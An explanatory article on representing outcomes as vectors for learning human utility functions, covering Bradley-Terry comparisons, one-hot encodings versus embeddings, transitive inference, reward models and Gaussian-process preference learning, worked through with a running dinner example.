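# Representing outcomes for learning human utility functions

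## What does it mean to turn an outcome into a vector?

Preference learning is the part of machine learning that tries to infer what a person values from their choices. An outcome is any possible state of affairs that a person can value, such as a dinner, a state of health or an answer from a chatbot. A comparison is a recorded judgement that a person prefers one outcome to another. A computer uses a list of comparisons to fit a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers.

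Computers fit functions to numbers, but most outcomes are described in words. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, study an AI assistant that has to learn the utility function of the human it serves, because only the human knows it. In their example, a retailer's employee decides on refunds, and one outcome might be "the company loses ten euros and the returns policy allowed it". They encode each such description as a vector, an ordered list of numbers, so that a neural network or another standard model can represent the utility as a function of that vector. The rule that turns outcomes into vectors is called the encoding, and it determines which outcomes count as similar and therefore how far a judgement about one outcome is evidence about another.

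### Utilities, lotteries and comparisons

An ordinal utility function records only the order of a person's preferences, while a cardinal one also records how far apart the outcomes are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the difference with someone who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent this order as well as 100, 2 and 1 do. Measuring the distances requires lotteries, which are lists of outcomes with a probability for each. The person chooses between a sure trip to Bangkok and a lottery that gives some chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, and the chance is varied until the person has no preference between the two. If the chance of Cardiff is then 3/4, Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Its utility is 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they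 are set at 1 and 5. Both scales fit the person's choices equally well, so the zero point and unit are conventions, as they are for temperature.

Lottery questions are slow work, and most data sets hold plain comparisons instead. People answer those inconsistently, choosing the risotto on Monday and the stew on Tuesday. The Bradley-Terry model deals with this by predicting a probability:

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(i) − u(j))))

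The right-hand side is the logistic function, usually written σ, applied to the difference in utility. When two outcomes have equal utility, each has a 50% chance of being preferred under the model. The better outcome's chance rises to 73% with a gap of 1 and 88% with a gap of 2. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, derive the formula by assuming that each judge compares the true utilities plus a personal bias for each outcome, and that the difference between the two biases follows a standard logistic distribution. If the difference is Gaussian, the result is Thurstone's similar model of 1927.

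Fitting the model means choosing utilities that make the recorded judgements likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss, the quantity that the computer makes as small as it can, for N comparisons:

Loss = −(1/N) × the sum of log σ(u(winner) − u(loser))

A comparison adds 0.31 to the sum if the chosen outcome's utility is 1 higher than the other's. If it is 1 lower, the comparison adds 1.31, so fitting adjusts the two utilities to better match the person's choice.

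Both formulas depend only on differences between utilities, so adding 10 to every utility leaves each prediction unchanged. Comparisons therefore determine utilities only up to an added constant, which has to be set by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) makes the utilities sum to zero. Comparisons determine utilities up to a single constant only if they link the outcomes. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) note in *ResponseRank* that if people compare poems with poems and code with code, but never compare a poem with code, the data give no basis for ranking one against the other.

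The zero point of a Bradley-Terry utility can be chosen freely, but the unit cannot, because doubling every utility would change a predicted 73% chance of choosing one outcome over another to 88%. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) explains that the model sets the scale of the logistic noise to 1, so it measures utility in units of the person's own inconsistency. Benavoli and colleagues point out that noise-free preferences fit any transformation of the utility that keeps the order, so a person who never wavered would reveal only how they rank the outcomes. The distances between outcomes in a Bradley-Terry utility therefore depend on how reliably someone picks one over another, whereas the distances in a lottery-based utility depend on how much risk that person would accept. The two scales may agree, but neither derivation implies that they do.

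### Three dinners, written two ways

Suppose a person chooses among mushroom risotto (A), beef risotto (B) and beef stew (C). A one-hot encoding gives each outcome its own coordinate, which is 1 for that outcome and 0 for the others. An embedding lets outcomes share coordinates, called features, so that some outcomes can lie closer together than others. In the invented embedding below, the first feature is roughly how much the dish is a risotto and the second is how beefy it is.

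| Dinner | Embedding | One-hot encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom risotto (A) | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Beef risotto (B) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Beef stew (C) | (0, 1) | (0, 0, 1) |

The inner product of two vectors, found by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results, measures their similarity. In the embedding, the inner product is A·B = 0.8 for the two risottos, B·C = 0.6 for the two beef dishes, and A·C = 0 for mushroom risotto and stew. Because all the vectors have length 1, a larger inner product means a shorter distance, and the corresponding distances are 0.63, 0.89 and 1.41. In the one-hot encoding, every inner product between different dinners is 0 and every distance is 1.41. Beef risotto is then as far from mushroom risotto as from stew, and it would be just as far from a night without dinner if that were on the list.

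The simplest utility on vectors is linear, u(x) = w·x, where w holds one weight per coordinate. If the risotto feature has weight 2 and the beef feature has weight 1, then mushroom risotto has utility 2, beef risotto has 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2, and stew has 1. The one-hot vectors give the same utilities if w = (2, 2.2, 1), which is just the list of utilities. Any utility function on a finite list of outcomes can be written this way, so a linear rule on one-hot vectors assumes nothing about the person's tastes.

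A linear utility function on an embedding does assume something, though three dinners are too few to show it. Since the zero point is free, only two gaps between the three utilities matter, and two weights can reproduce any two gaps. If we add a soupy beef risotto at (0.6, 0.8), the weights above give it a utility of 2.0 before the person has tasted it.

The Bradley-Terry model works with either encoding, because the difference in utility between two outcomes is w·(x − y), where x and y are their vectors. For one-hot vectors, x − y has a single 1, a single −1 and zeros elsewhere. For features, as Sun and colleagues explain, the model becomes ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two feature vectors, an extension that they trace to Springall in 1973. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, treat both cases with one formula and call the version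 with a coordinate per item a trivial embedding that "merely enumerates the alternatives". (They keep the name "one-hot" for vectors that mark an item's class, so that two items in the same class get the same vector. The more usual meaning is one coordinate per item.)

### Unseen comparisons and unseen outcomes

People say that a model "generalises" when it predicts choices outside its data, and for preferences the word covers two quite different abilities.

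An unseen comparison is a pair of outcomes that the person never compared with each other, though they compared each one with other outcomes. Kaufmann and colleagues give an example that carries over to the dinners. Someone who strongly prefers mushroom risotto to stew, but only weakly prefers it to beef risotto, probably prefers beef risotto to stew. The Bradley-Terry model lets us calculate how likely they are to choose it. If the person chooses mushroom risotto over stew nine times in ten (odds of 9 to 1) and over beef risotto six times in ten (odds of 1.5 to 1), the odds of choosing beef risotto over stew are 9 / 1.5, or 6 to 1, which is a probability of 86%. This calculation doesn't use any similarity between the dishes. It requires only that each dinner has a single utility that stays the same across comparisons, and a one-hot encoding is enough for that. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to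 Agentic AI* lists transitive preferences and a single number per outcome among the model's assumptions, and adds that real preferences often violate them.

An unseen outcome, such as a new dinner, appears in no recorded comparison. A one-hot encoding gives the new dinner its own coordinate, which is 0 in every recorded difference, so the coordinate's weight doesn't affect the loss and can't be learned from the comparisons. An embedding describes the new dinner with the same features as the old ones, so the weights fitted to the old dinners also give it a score, which may or may not be accurate.

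Which ability matters depends on the task. Sun and colleagues contrast two uses of the Bradley-Terry model with language models. The first is a public "arena", where people compare the answers of competing chatbots; one such data set covers 130 chatbots and more than 1.7 million comparisons. A separate score for each chatbot is enough here, since nobody needs a score for a chatbot that has not yet competed. The second is training a reward model, which is usually built on a language model and learns from human comparisons to score outputs. Developers want it to score answers that no human has judged. Its training data are also sparse, because each answer typically appears in only one comparison, so N answers come with N/2 comparisons. Sun and colleagues conclude that a separate score for every answer is impractical and that the reward model has to work from features.

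### What adding two vectors means

Vectors invite arithmetic, and the same sum means different things in the two encodings.

Every lottery over a fixed list of outcomes can be written as a weighted average of their one-hot vectors, with the probabilities as weights. For example, a coin toss between mushroom risotto and stew is (0.5, 0, 0.5), half of risotto's vector plus half of stew's. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability, which is again w·x. For the coin toss, this is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

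In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem that gives the conditions under which a person's preferences follow this linear rule. The person must be able to compare any two lotteries, and the preferences must be transitive. They must also be continuous, meaning that for any outcome between a better and a worse one, some lottery over those two is exactly as good. Finally, they must satisfy independence, meaning that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, doesn't change their order. Preferences meet all four conditions if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks the lotteries in the same order.

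Real people do not always satisfy these axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from the economist Maurice Allais, in which one ticket is drawn from 100. People first choose between $2,400 for certain and a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. They then choose between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, with nothing on the rest. Many take the certain money in the first choice and the $2,500 gamble in the second. If each option is written as a vector of probabilities over the outcomes $0, $2,400 and $2,500, the riskier option minus the safer one is (0.01, −0.34, 0.33) in both choices. A linear utility must therefore favour the riskier option in both choices or in neither. So the guarantee holds for people who satisfy the axioms, and decision theorists still argue over whether the people or the independence axiom is at fault.

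Averaging the embeddings of the same two dinners gives (0.5, 0.5), which is another point in feature space rather than a coin toss between them. If it describes any dish, that dish is half as risotto-like as the mushroom risotto and half as beefy as the stew. A linear utility also assigns it 1.5, but here the number is a guess about how much the person would like a particular dish, and no axiom about lotteries supports it. Someone may love both dinners and hate the blend. The vector for beef risotto also shows that a combination of vectors need not represent a lottery. It equals 0.8 times the vector for mushroom risotto plus 0.6 times the vector for stew, and these weights can't be probabilities because they add up to 1.4.

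The two kinds of sum are easy to confuse, as an exchange in the comments on Jan Hendrik Kirchner's post about inferring utility functions shows. Kirchner, who also trained a neural network on simulated comparisons, wanted to avoid listing every possible outcome. He suggested that one could perhaps value a small set of basic outcomes and construct the others from them using a semantic embedding, in which texts with similar meanings lie close together. A commenter objected that the utility of having both chocolate and vanilla ice cream is not in general the sum of the utilities of having each alone. Kirchner answered that word embeddings have linear structure (the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen") and that utility is linear by definition, so the utility of A is half the utility of 2A. The commenter replied that the coefficients in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem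 are probabilities. The utility of a 50% chance of each flavour is the average of the two utilities, but "2A" would have to mean a lottery that yields A with probability 2, which is impossible.

The commenter is right about the theorem, but neither of them raised a further problem. The zero point of a utility scale is arbitrary, so "the sum of two utilities" has no fixed meaning. The claim makes sense only if we measure each utility from a common baseline, such as an evening without ice cream. It then means that the second flavour adds as much after the first as it would alone, which is false for most people.

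Kirchner conceded that the utilities do not simply add, and tentatively suggested looking for an embedding in which the vectors for the two flavours add up to something comparable to having both, and in which utility is linear. The commenter replied that these two requirements together imply that the utilities add, which Kirchner had just conceded they do not, and saw no reason to expect utility to be linear in existing language embeddings. Utility might be linear in an embedding built from the person's own preferences, but building it could amount to solving the whole problem. The commenter's most charitable version of the idea was to learn the embedding from many other people's preferences and then fit only the weights to the person in question.

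One can keep part of Kirchner's proposal by dropping the requirement that the vectors add. For example, ice cream could have three features: chocolate, vanilla, and both at once. Chocolate alone is (1, 0, 0), vanilla alone is (0, 1, 0), and the two together are (1, 1, 1). With weights of 3, 2 and −1.5, the pair is worth 3.5 instead of 3 + 2 = 5, and the utility is still linear in the features. This requires knowing in advance which combinations matter. Adding a feature for every possible combination would remove that requirement, but then the utility of each combination could take any value, as in a one-hot encoding.

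## What can be learned when every outcome has its own coordinate?

As the three dinners showed, a linear utility on one-hot vectors is a table with one free number per outcome, and it can represent any tastes over those outcomes. But only the comparisons connect one entry to another, so they determine what the table can predict.

The same trade-off arises in modelling travel survey data, as Arkoudi, Azevedo and Pereira (2021) explain in *Combining Discrete Choice Models and Neural Networks through Embeddings*. Modellers often give each occupation its own coordinate, so the weight for a rare occupation depends only on the few travellers who have it.

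### One comparison, one step

A computer can fit the table by gradient descent, which starts from some initial weights and repeatedly moves them in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. For one comparison under the Bradley-Terry model, a step is

new w = old w + step size × (1 − p) × (x_winner − x_loser)

where p is the probability that the old weights give to the choice the person made. Suppose that all three dinners start at 0 and the person prefers mushroom risotto (A) to stew (C). Then p is 0.5 and the difference between the vectors is (1, 0, −1), so a step of size 1 moves the weights to (0.5, 0, −0.5). If the person makes the same choice again, p is already 0.73, and the second step moves each of the two weights by only 0.27.

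Beef risotto (B) took no part in the comparison, so its weight stays at 0. Every unseen outcome likewise keeps its starting weight, because each step adds a multiple of x_winner − x_loser, which is 0 in every coordinate except the winner's and the loser's. This holds for any number of comparisons in any order. Momentum and adaptive step sizes, two common refinements of gradient descent, make no difference, because they only accumulate and rescale the same zeros. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can move an unseen outcome's weight, but only towards 0, which is another default.

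After the single comparison above, the table gives a 62% chance that the person prefers beef risotto to stew. That number comes entirely from the convention that an unknown dinner is average, though it's easy to mistake for a finding. If beef risotto had started at 2 instead of 0, the table would now rank it above both other dinners.

The Elo system in chess uses this update rule. The winner of a game gains a constant times one minus the win probability computed from the two players' ratings, the loser drops by the same amount, and a newcomer starts at a conventional score such as 1500. Elo ratings are therefore one-hot Bradley-Terry utilities updated after each game, with one unit of utility equal to about 174 points.

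### Predictions along a path

The comparison graph has a point for each outcome and a link between any two outcomes the person has compared. Suppose the person prefers A to B and B to C, but has never compared A with C. A single step on both comparisons together adds 0.5 to B's weight because B was preferred to C, and subtracts 0.5 because A was preferred to B, so the weights are again (0.5, 0, −0.5). The table gives a 73% chance that the person prefers A to C, but only 62% for each of the two choices the person made. The prediction is more confident for the unseen comparison because the difference in weight between the ends of a path in the graph is the sum of the differences along it.

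Psychologists call this kind of reasoning transitive inference. In the standard task, people or animals learn the order of neighbouring items in a hidden ranking and then judge pairs from further apart. They tend to do better on distant pairs than on neighbouring ones, which is known as the symbolic distance effect. In one experiment, 34 volunteers learned which of two unfamiliar objects was more "brispy", a made-up quality. They were right 86% of the time on the neighbouring pairs they had practised and 97% of the time on more distant pairs from the same list, which they had never seen together. A small neural network with one-hot inputs scored 79% and 98% on the same task.

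A very simple model can do this. In *Transitive reasoning as linear classification*, Ferrera, Lippl and colleagues (2026) fit a linear classifier to the standard task by least squares, with no explicit assumption that the items have an order. Applying the fitted classifier to single items gives a score for each, which ranks them, and subtracting one item's score from another's gives the choice for any pair. Lippl, Kay and colleagues (2024) explain the general reason in *A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*. A model that adds separate contributions from the two items can represent only transitive relations.

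It matters that the table is fitted to differences. Jensen, Muñoz and colleagues (2015) report in *Implicit Value Updating Explains Transitive Inference Performance* that models that learn from reward prediction errors, such as Q-learning, routinely fail at transitive inference, even though they too can keep one number per item. To see why, take a list ranked from A down to E in which only neighbours are paired. Choosing B is right against C and wrong against A, and choosing D is right against E and wrong against C. If all pairs come up equally often, B and D earn the same average reward, although B is two places higher. The Bradley-Terry table separates them because its updates depend on the opponent's number. Losing to A lowers B's number only slightly once A's is high, and beating E raises D's number only slightly once E's is low.

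A path guarantees a prediction, but the prediction can still be wrong. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (Vadori and Savani, 2024) discusses cases in which Elo ratings fail to preserve a transitive order. Suppose a person compares each pair of three dinners 100 times and picks A over B 51 times, A over C 51 times and B over C 99 times. The majority choices give the order A, B, C. But at the best fit, each outcome's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, so with equally many comparisons per pair, the outcome with the most wins gets the highest utility. B has 148 wins and A has 102, so the table puts B first. The error comes from the Bradley-Terry assumption that differences in utility fix all three probabilities, not from the one-hot encoding, which can represent the order A, B, C. Vadori and Savani show that Elo ratings do preserve the order after a suitable invertible transformation.

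### Where the gaps come from

Perfectly consistent choices determine only the order of the outcomes, not the distances between their utilities in a fitted table. Widening every gap always lowers the Bradley-Terry loss further, so the utilities keep spreading until training stops or a penalty limits them.

Jan Hendrik Kirchner's toy experiments, in the post discussed earlier, began with this case. Kirchner trained a neural network on simulated, noise-free comparisons between the items of a list. After 20,000 training steps, the loss was close to zero, and the utilities rose by roughly the same amount from each item to the next. A chooser who ranked the items in the same order but cared much more about some differences than others would have produced the same data, so the even spacing doesn't show that the simulated chooser cared equally about each difference.

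*Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026) proves a theorem that may explain the equal steps. If each item in a list must score higher than the next by at least a fixed margin, the scores with the smallest sum of squares have equal gaps. In Singh's trained models, however, the gaps were wider at the two ends of the list. Singh attributes this to the end items having one neighbour instead of two, but that is also true in the theorem, where the gaps are still equal.

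A more likely cause is that training used a gradual loss instead of a fixed margin. For five ranked outcomes, each compared only with its neighbours, minimising the summed Bradley-Terry loss plus 0.05 times the sum of squared utilities gives gaps of 1.30, 0.85, 0.85 and 1.30. The penalty may therefore explain why a top-ranked outcome appears far ahead of the rest.

### Groups that no comparison joins

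In the earlier example, where nobody compares a poem with code, the comparison graph has two disconnected parts. Each part has its own arbitrary zero point, so the two sets of utilities aren't on the same scale.

Gradient descent hides this problem. Each step raises the winner's utility by exactly as much as it lowers the loser's, so the average utility of each group stays where it started. If every utility starts at 0, the average poem and the average program end up with the same utility. The table then predicts with high confidence that the person prefers the best poem to a mediocre program, even though none of their choices support this.

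The volunteers who learned about brispiness made the same assumption. They had learned two separate lists of six objects, and when they compared objects across the lists, they tended to judge by position. For example, they rated the top object of the second list as brispier than the second object of the first. The experimenters then gave them 20 trials on one pair, which showed that the bottom object of the first list was brispier than the top object of the second. That was enough for many of them to place all twelve objects in one order. However, median accuracy fell from 88% to 80%, and the weaker half mostly treated the new fact as an isolated exception. *An active neural mechanism for relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly* describes this ability to combine lists, called list-linking, in humans and animals.

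The one-hot network also treated the link as an exception when its later training contained only the linking pair. A table would do even worse with the same training, because only two of its twelve numbers would change. Suppose each list runs from 2.5 down to −2.5 in steps of 1. The bottom object of the first list and the top object of the second would have to pass each other at 0, and by then each would have passed two members of its own list. Refitting the table to the old and new comparisons together fixes this, because the old comparisons keep each list in order while the whole second list moves below the first. The experimenters fixed the network differently, by letting each update also shift other objects in proportion to the network's certainty about their relation to the compared object.

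### Mistakes and cycles

Kirchner's second experiment made 10% of the simulated choices random, and the network still recovered the right order. If those random choices are equally likely to go either way, the better outcome is still chosen 95% of the time, so training steps in the right direction far outnumber those in the wrong direction.

The third experiment added a preference cycle, which no utility function can reproduce. Suppose someone prefers vanilla to chocolate, chocolate to mint and mint to vanilla. If all three utilities start at 0, each gains 0.5 for the flavour's win and loses 0.5 for its defeat, so they stay at 0. The loss has no other low points, so three equal utilities are the best fit. Kirchner's network similarly pushed the utilities around the cycle close together, but it still approximated the overall order reasonably well.

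A commenter on the post described the alternative of looking for the order that contradicts the fewest comparisons. For the ice creams, this would mean arbitrarily reversing one of the three preferences. Finding such an order is also NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known.

Kirchner found the squashing exciting. If people confuse two outcomes because they value them almost equally, the confusions would show how far apart the outcomes are in value, and people would not have to answer long series of lottery questions. However, Cheng and Lippl (2026) show in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* that the squashing can arise without near-equal values. They study a ranked list with a single exception that creates a cycle, representing the items by orthogonal vectors, as a one-hot encoding does. A model that scores each item separately gives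 equal scores to every item in the cycle and ranks the others correctly, because this spreads the unavoidable error evenly. For the order A, B, C, D, E plus the exception "D over B", least squares gives utilities of 1, 0, 0, 0 and −1.

The result is the same whether the person is nearly indifferent between B, C and D or has firm preferences that form a cycle. Kirchner's reading is right only in the first case. Asking each question several times would distinguish the two cases, since only a nearly indifferent person would give mixed answers.

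Firm cycles do occur. Cheng and Lippl give the example of Texas Hold'em poker, where one starting hand can be favoured to beat a second, the second to beat a third, and the third to beat the first.

### Networks that judge pairs

A neural network that takes both items as input and outputs a verdict doesn't have to give each item a score, so it can store a cycle. Cheng and Lippl analyse very wide networks with a fixed random hidden layer. The networks' output for a new pair is always a difference between two scores, and for pairs in the training data they add a memorised correction. The conjunctivity factor, which ranges from 0 to 1, describes how strongly the hidden layer mixes the two items. At 0, the network reduces to a table of outcomes. At 1, it is a table of pairs, with 66 entries for twelve outcomes. Such a table can memorise any set of judgements but predicts nothing about a new pair,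 because no entry is evidence about another. An ordinary network with one hidden layer of rectified linear units has a factor of about 0.15.

Storing the exception can distort the network's other rankings. In a list of nine items with the exception "6 over 4", the scores tend to run backwards within the cycle, and this distortion can spread until the network ranks item 7 above item 3. A stronger penalty on the weights makes this error more likely. A table of outcomes can't store the exception, but it never makes this error.

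Cheng and Lippl found similar errors in four small language models they trained on invented hierarchies of sports teams and on poker hands. The models mostly did better than chance on new pairs from the same side of the cycle. On pairs that spanned the cycle, some models did well, while others were wrong more often than right.

Even without exceptions, a network trained on pairs needs some pressure towards simple solutions. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (2025) explains that keeping the weights small favours learning one consistent order over memorising each pair separately. Singh found support for this by training small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on neighbouring pairs from lists of 10, 15 and 20 items. Each item had its own token and so its own vector, with no similarity built in. The vectors lined up in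 the hidden order, and the models judged unseen distant pairs correctly, but only with weight decay, which keeps the weights small. The ability also faded with further training. Singh reports every result at the training step where accuracy on the unseen pairs peaked, and identifying that step requires already having the answers.

### Can a network score a new outcome?

One reader of Kirchner's post asked what a neural network offered over a simple Elo-like algorithm, and another suggested a plain table. Kirchner agreed that the network was overkill for the toy problem, but replied that it could generalise. An Elo system gives every new element the same initial score, whereas a network can use the element's similarity to older ones.

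Whether a neural network can generalize to new outcomes depends on how its inputs represent them. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of weights, and a one-hot input selects a single column of that matrix. The column for a new dinner affects no prediction in the training data, so gradient descent never changes it, just as it never changes an unseen entry in a table. The later layers do change, so unlike a table's entry, the new dinner's utility can move during training, but it moves arbitrarily. In the smallest possible network, the utility of outcome k is v × W_k, where W_k is the outcome's own weight and v is shared. If training raises v from 1 to 3, a new dinner with a random initial weight of 0.1 goes from 0.1 to 0.3, and one that started at −0.1 goes to −0.3. Swapping the labels of two new dinners would leave the training data unchanged, so over many random starts, each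 has the higher utility about half the time.

In *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2023) use this kind of symmetry to prove a related result about tasks that depend only on relations between symbols, such as deciding whether two symbols are the same. Fully connected networks, in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer, fail on symbols that are absent from the training data, however large the data set. Boix-Adserà and colleagues present this as support for a criticism of neural networks that Gary Marcus made in 1998. They also prove that transformers can solve such tasks for new symbols if the training data are large and varied enough. The transformer result doesn't help with learning one-hot utilities, because comparing labels can show whether two unfamiliar symbols match but not how much someone would enjoy dinner number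 4.

Kirchner also suggested that a network could score an interpolation between older elements. With one-hot inputs, the point halfway between two dinners represents a coin toss between them, and a table gives it the expected utility by averaging the two dinners' utilities. A network with nonlinear layers can give the coin toss almost any score, so the table is the better model here.

Kirchner's reply is right when the inputs describe the outcomes, but then a linear utility can also score new outcomes, as it did for the soupy beef risotto. Cheng and Lippl's language models had such inputs, because the names of poker hands had appeared in their earlier training. The models generalised better from the true ranking of the hands than from its reverse. A one-hot table would do equally well on both, because reversing every comparison only flips the sign of every utility.

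## How does an embedding carry a preference to outcomes nobody compared?

With one-hot vectors, a choice of mushroom risotto (A) over stew (C) left beef risotto (B) at its starting utility of 0. The same training step on the embedded dinners moves B as well. The embedding puts A at (1, 0), B at (0.8, 0.6) and C at (0, 1). If both weights start at 0, p is 0.5, and a step of size 1 gives

w = 0.5 × ((1, 0) − (0, 1)) = (0.5, −0.5)

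Mushroom risotto now has utility 0.5 and stew has −0.5. Beef risotto has utility 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1, although the comparison didn't include it.

We can get the same number from the similarities alone, since 0.5 × (B·A − B·C) = 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.1. Beef risotto gains a little because it is slightly more similar to the dinner the person chose than to the one they turned down. In the one-hot encoding, both inner products are 0, so beef risotto gains nothing.

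### A weighted sum of similarities

Later comparisons work the same way. Each step adds a multiple of x_winner − x_loser to the weights, so weights that start at 0 are always a sum of the vectors of compared outcomes, each with its own coefficient. The utility of any outcome x is therefore

u(x) = α₁(x₁·x) + α₂(x₂·x) + … + αₙ(xₙ·x)

where x₁ to xₙ are the outcomes that appeared in comparisons. An outcome's coefficient α rises by the step size times (1 − p) whenever the person chooses it, and falls by that amount whenever they reject it. If the person picks mushroom risotto over stew a second time, the two coefficients become 0.77 and −0.77, and beef risotto rises to 0.15.

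Each increase in a winner's coefficient comes with an equal decrease in a loser's, so the coefficients add up to 0 and only differences in similarity matter. For example, if we gave every dinner an extra coordinate of 1, meaning "this is a dinner", every inner product would rise by 1 and no prediction would change.

A comparison can even help predict a choice between two new dinners. After the first step, the soupy beef risotto at (0.6, 0.8) has utility −0.1, so the model gives a 55% chance that the person prefers the ordinary beef risotto to the soupy one. This prediction is weak, but a one-hot table would give only 50%.

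*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that reward models follow the same rule. The usual reward model applies a linear layer to the hidden representation, a list of numbers that a language model computes for a prompt and an answer. If only the linear layer is trained, one comparison changes the score of an unseen answer by the step size, times (1 − p), times the inner product of that answer's representation with the difference between the representations of the chosen and rejected answers. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) uses this set-up, with a linear layer on frozen representations from Google's Gemma 2. Its reward model picks the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts absent from its training data.

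Razin and colleagues also tested whether the representations matter. They trained two types of reward model to prefer four answers that agree with a statement over four that disagree, then reworded all eight. The usual reward models ranked every reworded pair correctly. The other type, implicit reward models, score an answer by how much more probable it has become under the trained language model than under the original. They also ranked the original answers perfectly, but got only about 2% of the reworded pairs right. Both types started from the same language models and used the same comparisons, so the failure came from the way the score was computed.

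The reason resembles the problem with one-hot tables. An implicit model's score depends on the particular tokens (words or pieces of words) in an answer, and raising the probability of one wording can lower that of another with the same meaning. For answers of a single token, Razin and colleagues prove that training never changes the difference in score between two unseen answers, so accuracy on them stays at 50%, as it would in a one-hot table. The usual reward models also lost some accuracy when the team trained them on a general chat data set and then paraphrased or translated the test answers, but they held up better than the implicit ones.

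### Other measures of similarity

The weighted sum still makes sense if we replace the inner product with another kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two outcomes. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−r² / 2ℓ²)

where r is the distance between the two vectors and ℓ, the length-scale, sets how quickly similarity fades. With ℓ = 1, the similarity is 0.82 between the two risottos, 0.67 between the two beef dishes and 0.37 between mushroom risotto and stew.

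Rasmussen and Williams (2006), in *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning*, require a kernel's table of similarities between outcomes to be positive semidefinite, which guarantees that it could be a table of covariances. A kernel that meets this requirement is an inner product in some space of features, possibly infinitely many. Even then, training needs only finitely many coefficients, because of the representer theorem, which *The Representer Theorem* credits to Kimeldorf and Wahba in 1970. If training minimises a loss plus a penalty on the size of the function, the best function is a weighted sum of similarities to the training outcomes, with one coefficient for each. According to *Regularized learning in RKHS and the representer theorem*, this holds for any loss.

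A more sophisticated kernel can't fix the one-hot encoding, at least if it depends only on distance. Any two different one-hot vectors are 1.41 apart, so with ℓ = 1 beef risotto has a similarity of 0.37 to both mushroom risotto and stew. The difference between these similarities is 0, so beef risotto's utility is also 0.

### How sure to be about the beef risotto

A Gaussian process turns a kernel into a probability distribution over utility functions, and data then narrow that distribution. Before any data, the utilities of any list of outcomes follow a joint normal distribution, usually with mean 0, and the kernel gives their covariances. Using the inner product as the kernel is the same as drawing each weight of a linear utility independently from a standard normal distribution. With this kernel, the two risottos' utilities have a correlation of 0.8.

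The arithmetic is exact if the person gives direct ratings instead of comparisons. Suppose they rate mushroom risotto 1 and stew −1, where 0 is the prior average, and each rating has a noise variance of 0.25. Benavoli and Azzimonti (2024), in *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, give the general formulas:

mean = k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ y

variance = k(x, x) − k*ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k*

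Here K holds the similarities among the rated outcomes, k* holds their similarities to the new one, y holds the ratings, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. Mushroom risotto and stew have an inner product of 0, so K + σ²I is just 1.25 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. For beef risotto this gives

mean = (0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × (−1)) / 1.25 = 0.16

variance = 1 − (0.8² + 0.6²) / 1.25 = 0.2

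| Kernel | Mean for beef risotto | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot inner product | 0 | 1 |
| Inner product on the embedding | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| Squared exponential on the embedding, ℓ = 1 | 0.17 | 0.30 |

The one-hot kernel and the embedding give similar mean predictions for beef risotto, because it lies almost midway between a dish the person likes and one they dislike. But the variances differ a lot, because the one-hot kernel leaves the dish's utility as uncertain as it was before the ratings, while the embedding supports a fairly confident prediction that it's middling.

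That confidence may be too high. Under the inner-product kernel, beef risotto has the same variance as the dinners the person rated, 0.2, because a linear utility on these two features makes its utility exactly 0.8 times that of mushroom risotto plus 0.6 times that of stew. The squared exponential kernel lets beef risotto's utility differ from that sum and gives it a higher variance. The ratings don't appear in the variance formula, so the variance would still be 0.2 if the person had rated the two dinners 100 and −100. The variance measures how well the rated outcomes cover the new one if the kernel is right, but a poor kernel can also produce a small variance.

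Even so, some estimate of uncertainty is better than none. *RewardUQ* (2026) points out that standard reward models give each answer a single score and ignore the uncertainty that comes from limited training data. It studies models that add upper and lower bounds to the score. Benavoli and colleagues give a stronger reason to model uncertainty. They prove that in their game between an AI assistant and a human with limited rationality, the assistant remains under human supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about the human's utility.

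### From ratings to comparisons

Chu and Ghahramani (2005), in *Preference Learning with Gaussian Processes*, apply the method to comparisons. They assume Gaussian noise in each utility, as in Thurstone's model, and look for the utilities f that minimise

−(sum of log probabilities of the recorded choices) + ½ fᵀ K⁻¹ f

The first part rewards agreement with the comparisons, and the second penalises utilities that the kernel makes improbable. At the minimum, the utility of a new outcome is again a weighted sum of its similarities to the compared ones.

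A comparison shows only which utility is larger, so the updated distribution is no longer normal and the exact formulas above don't apply. Chu and Ghahramani approximate this distribution with a normal one centred on the best-fitting utilities. When they predict a choice between two outcomes, they add the uncertainty about the difference in utility to the noise, which moves the probability towards 50% for outcomes that the data barely cover.

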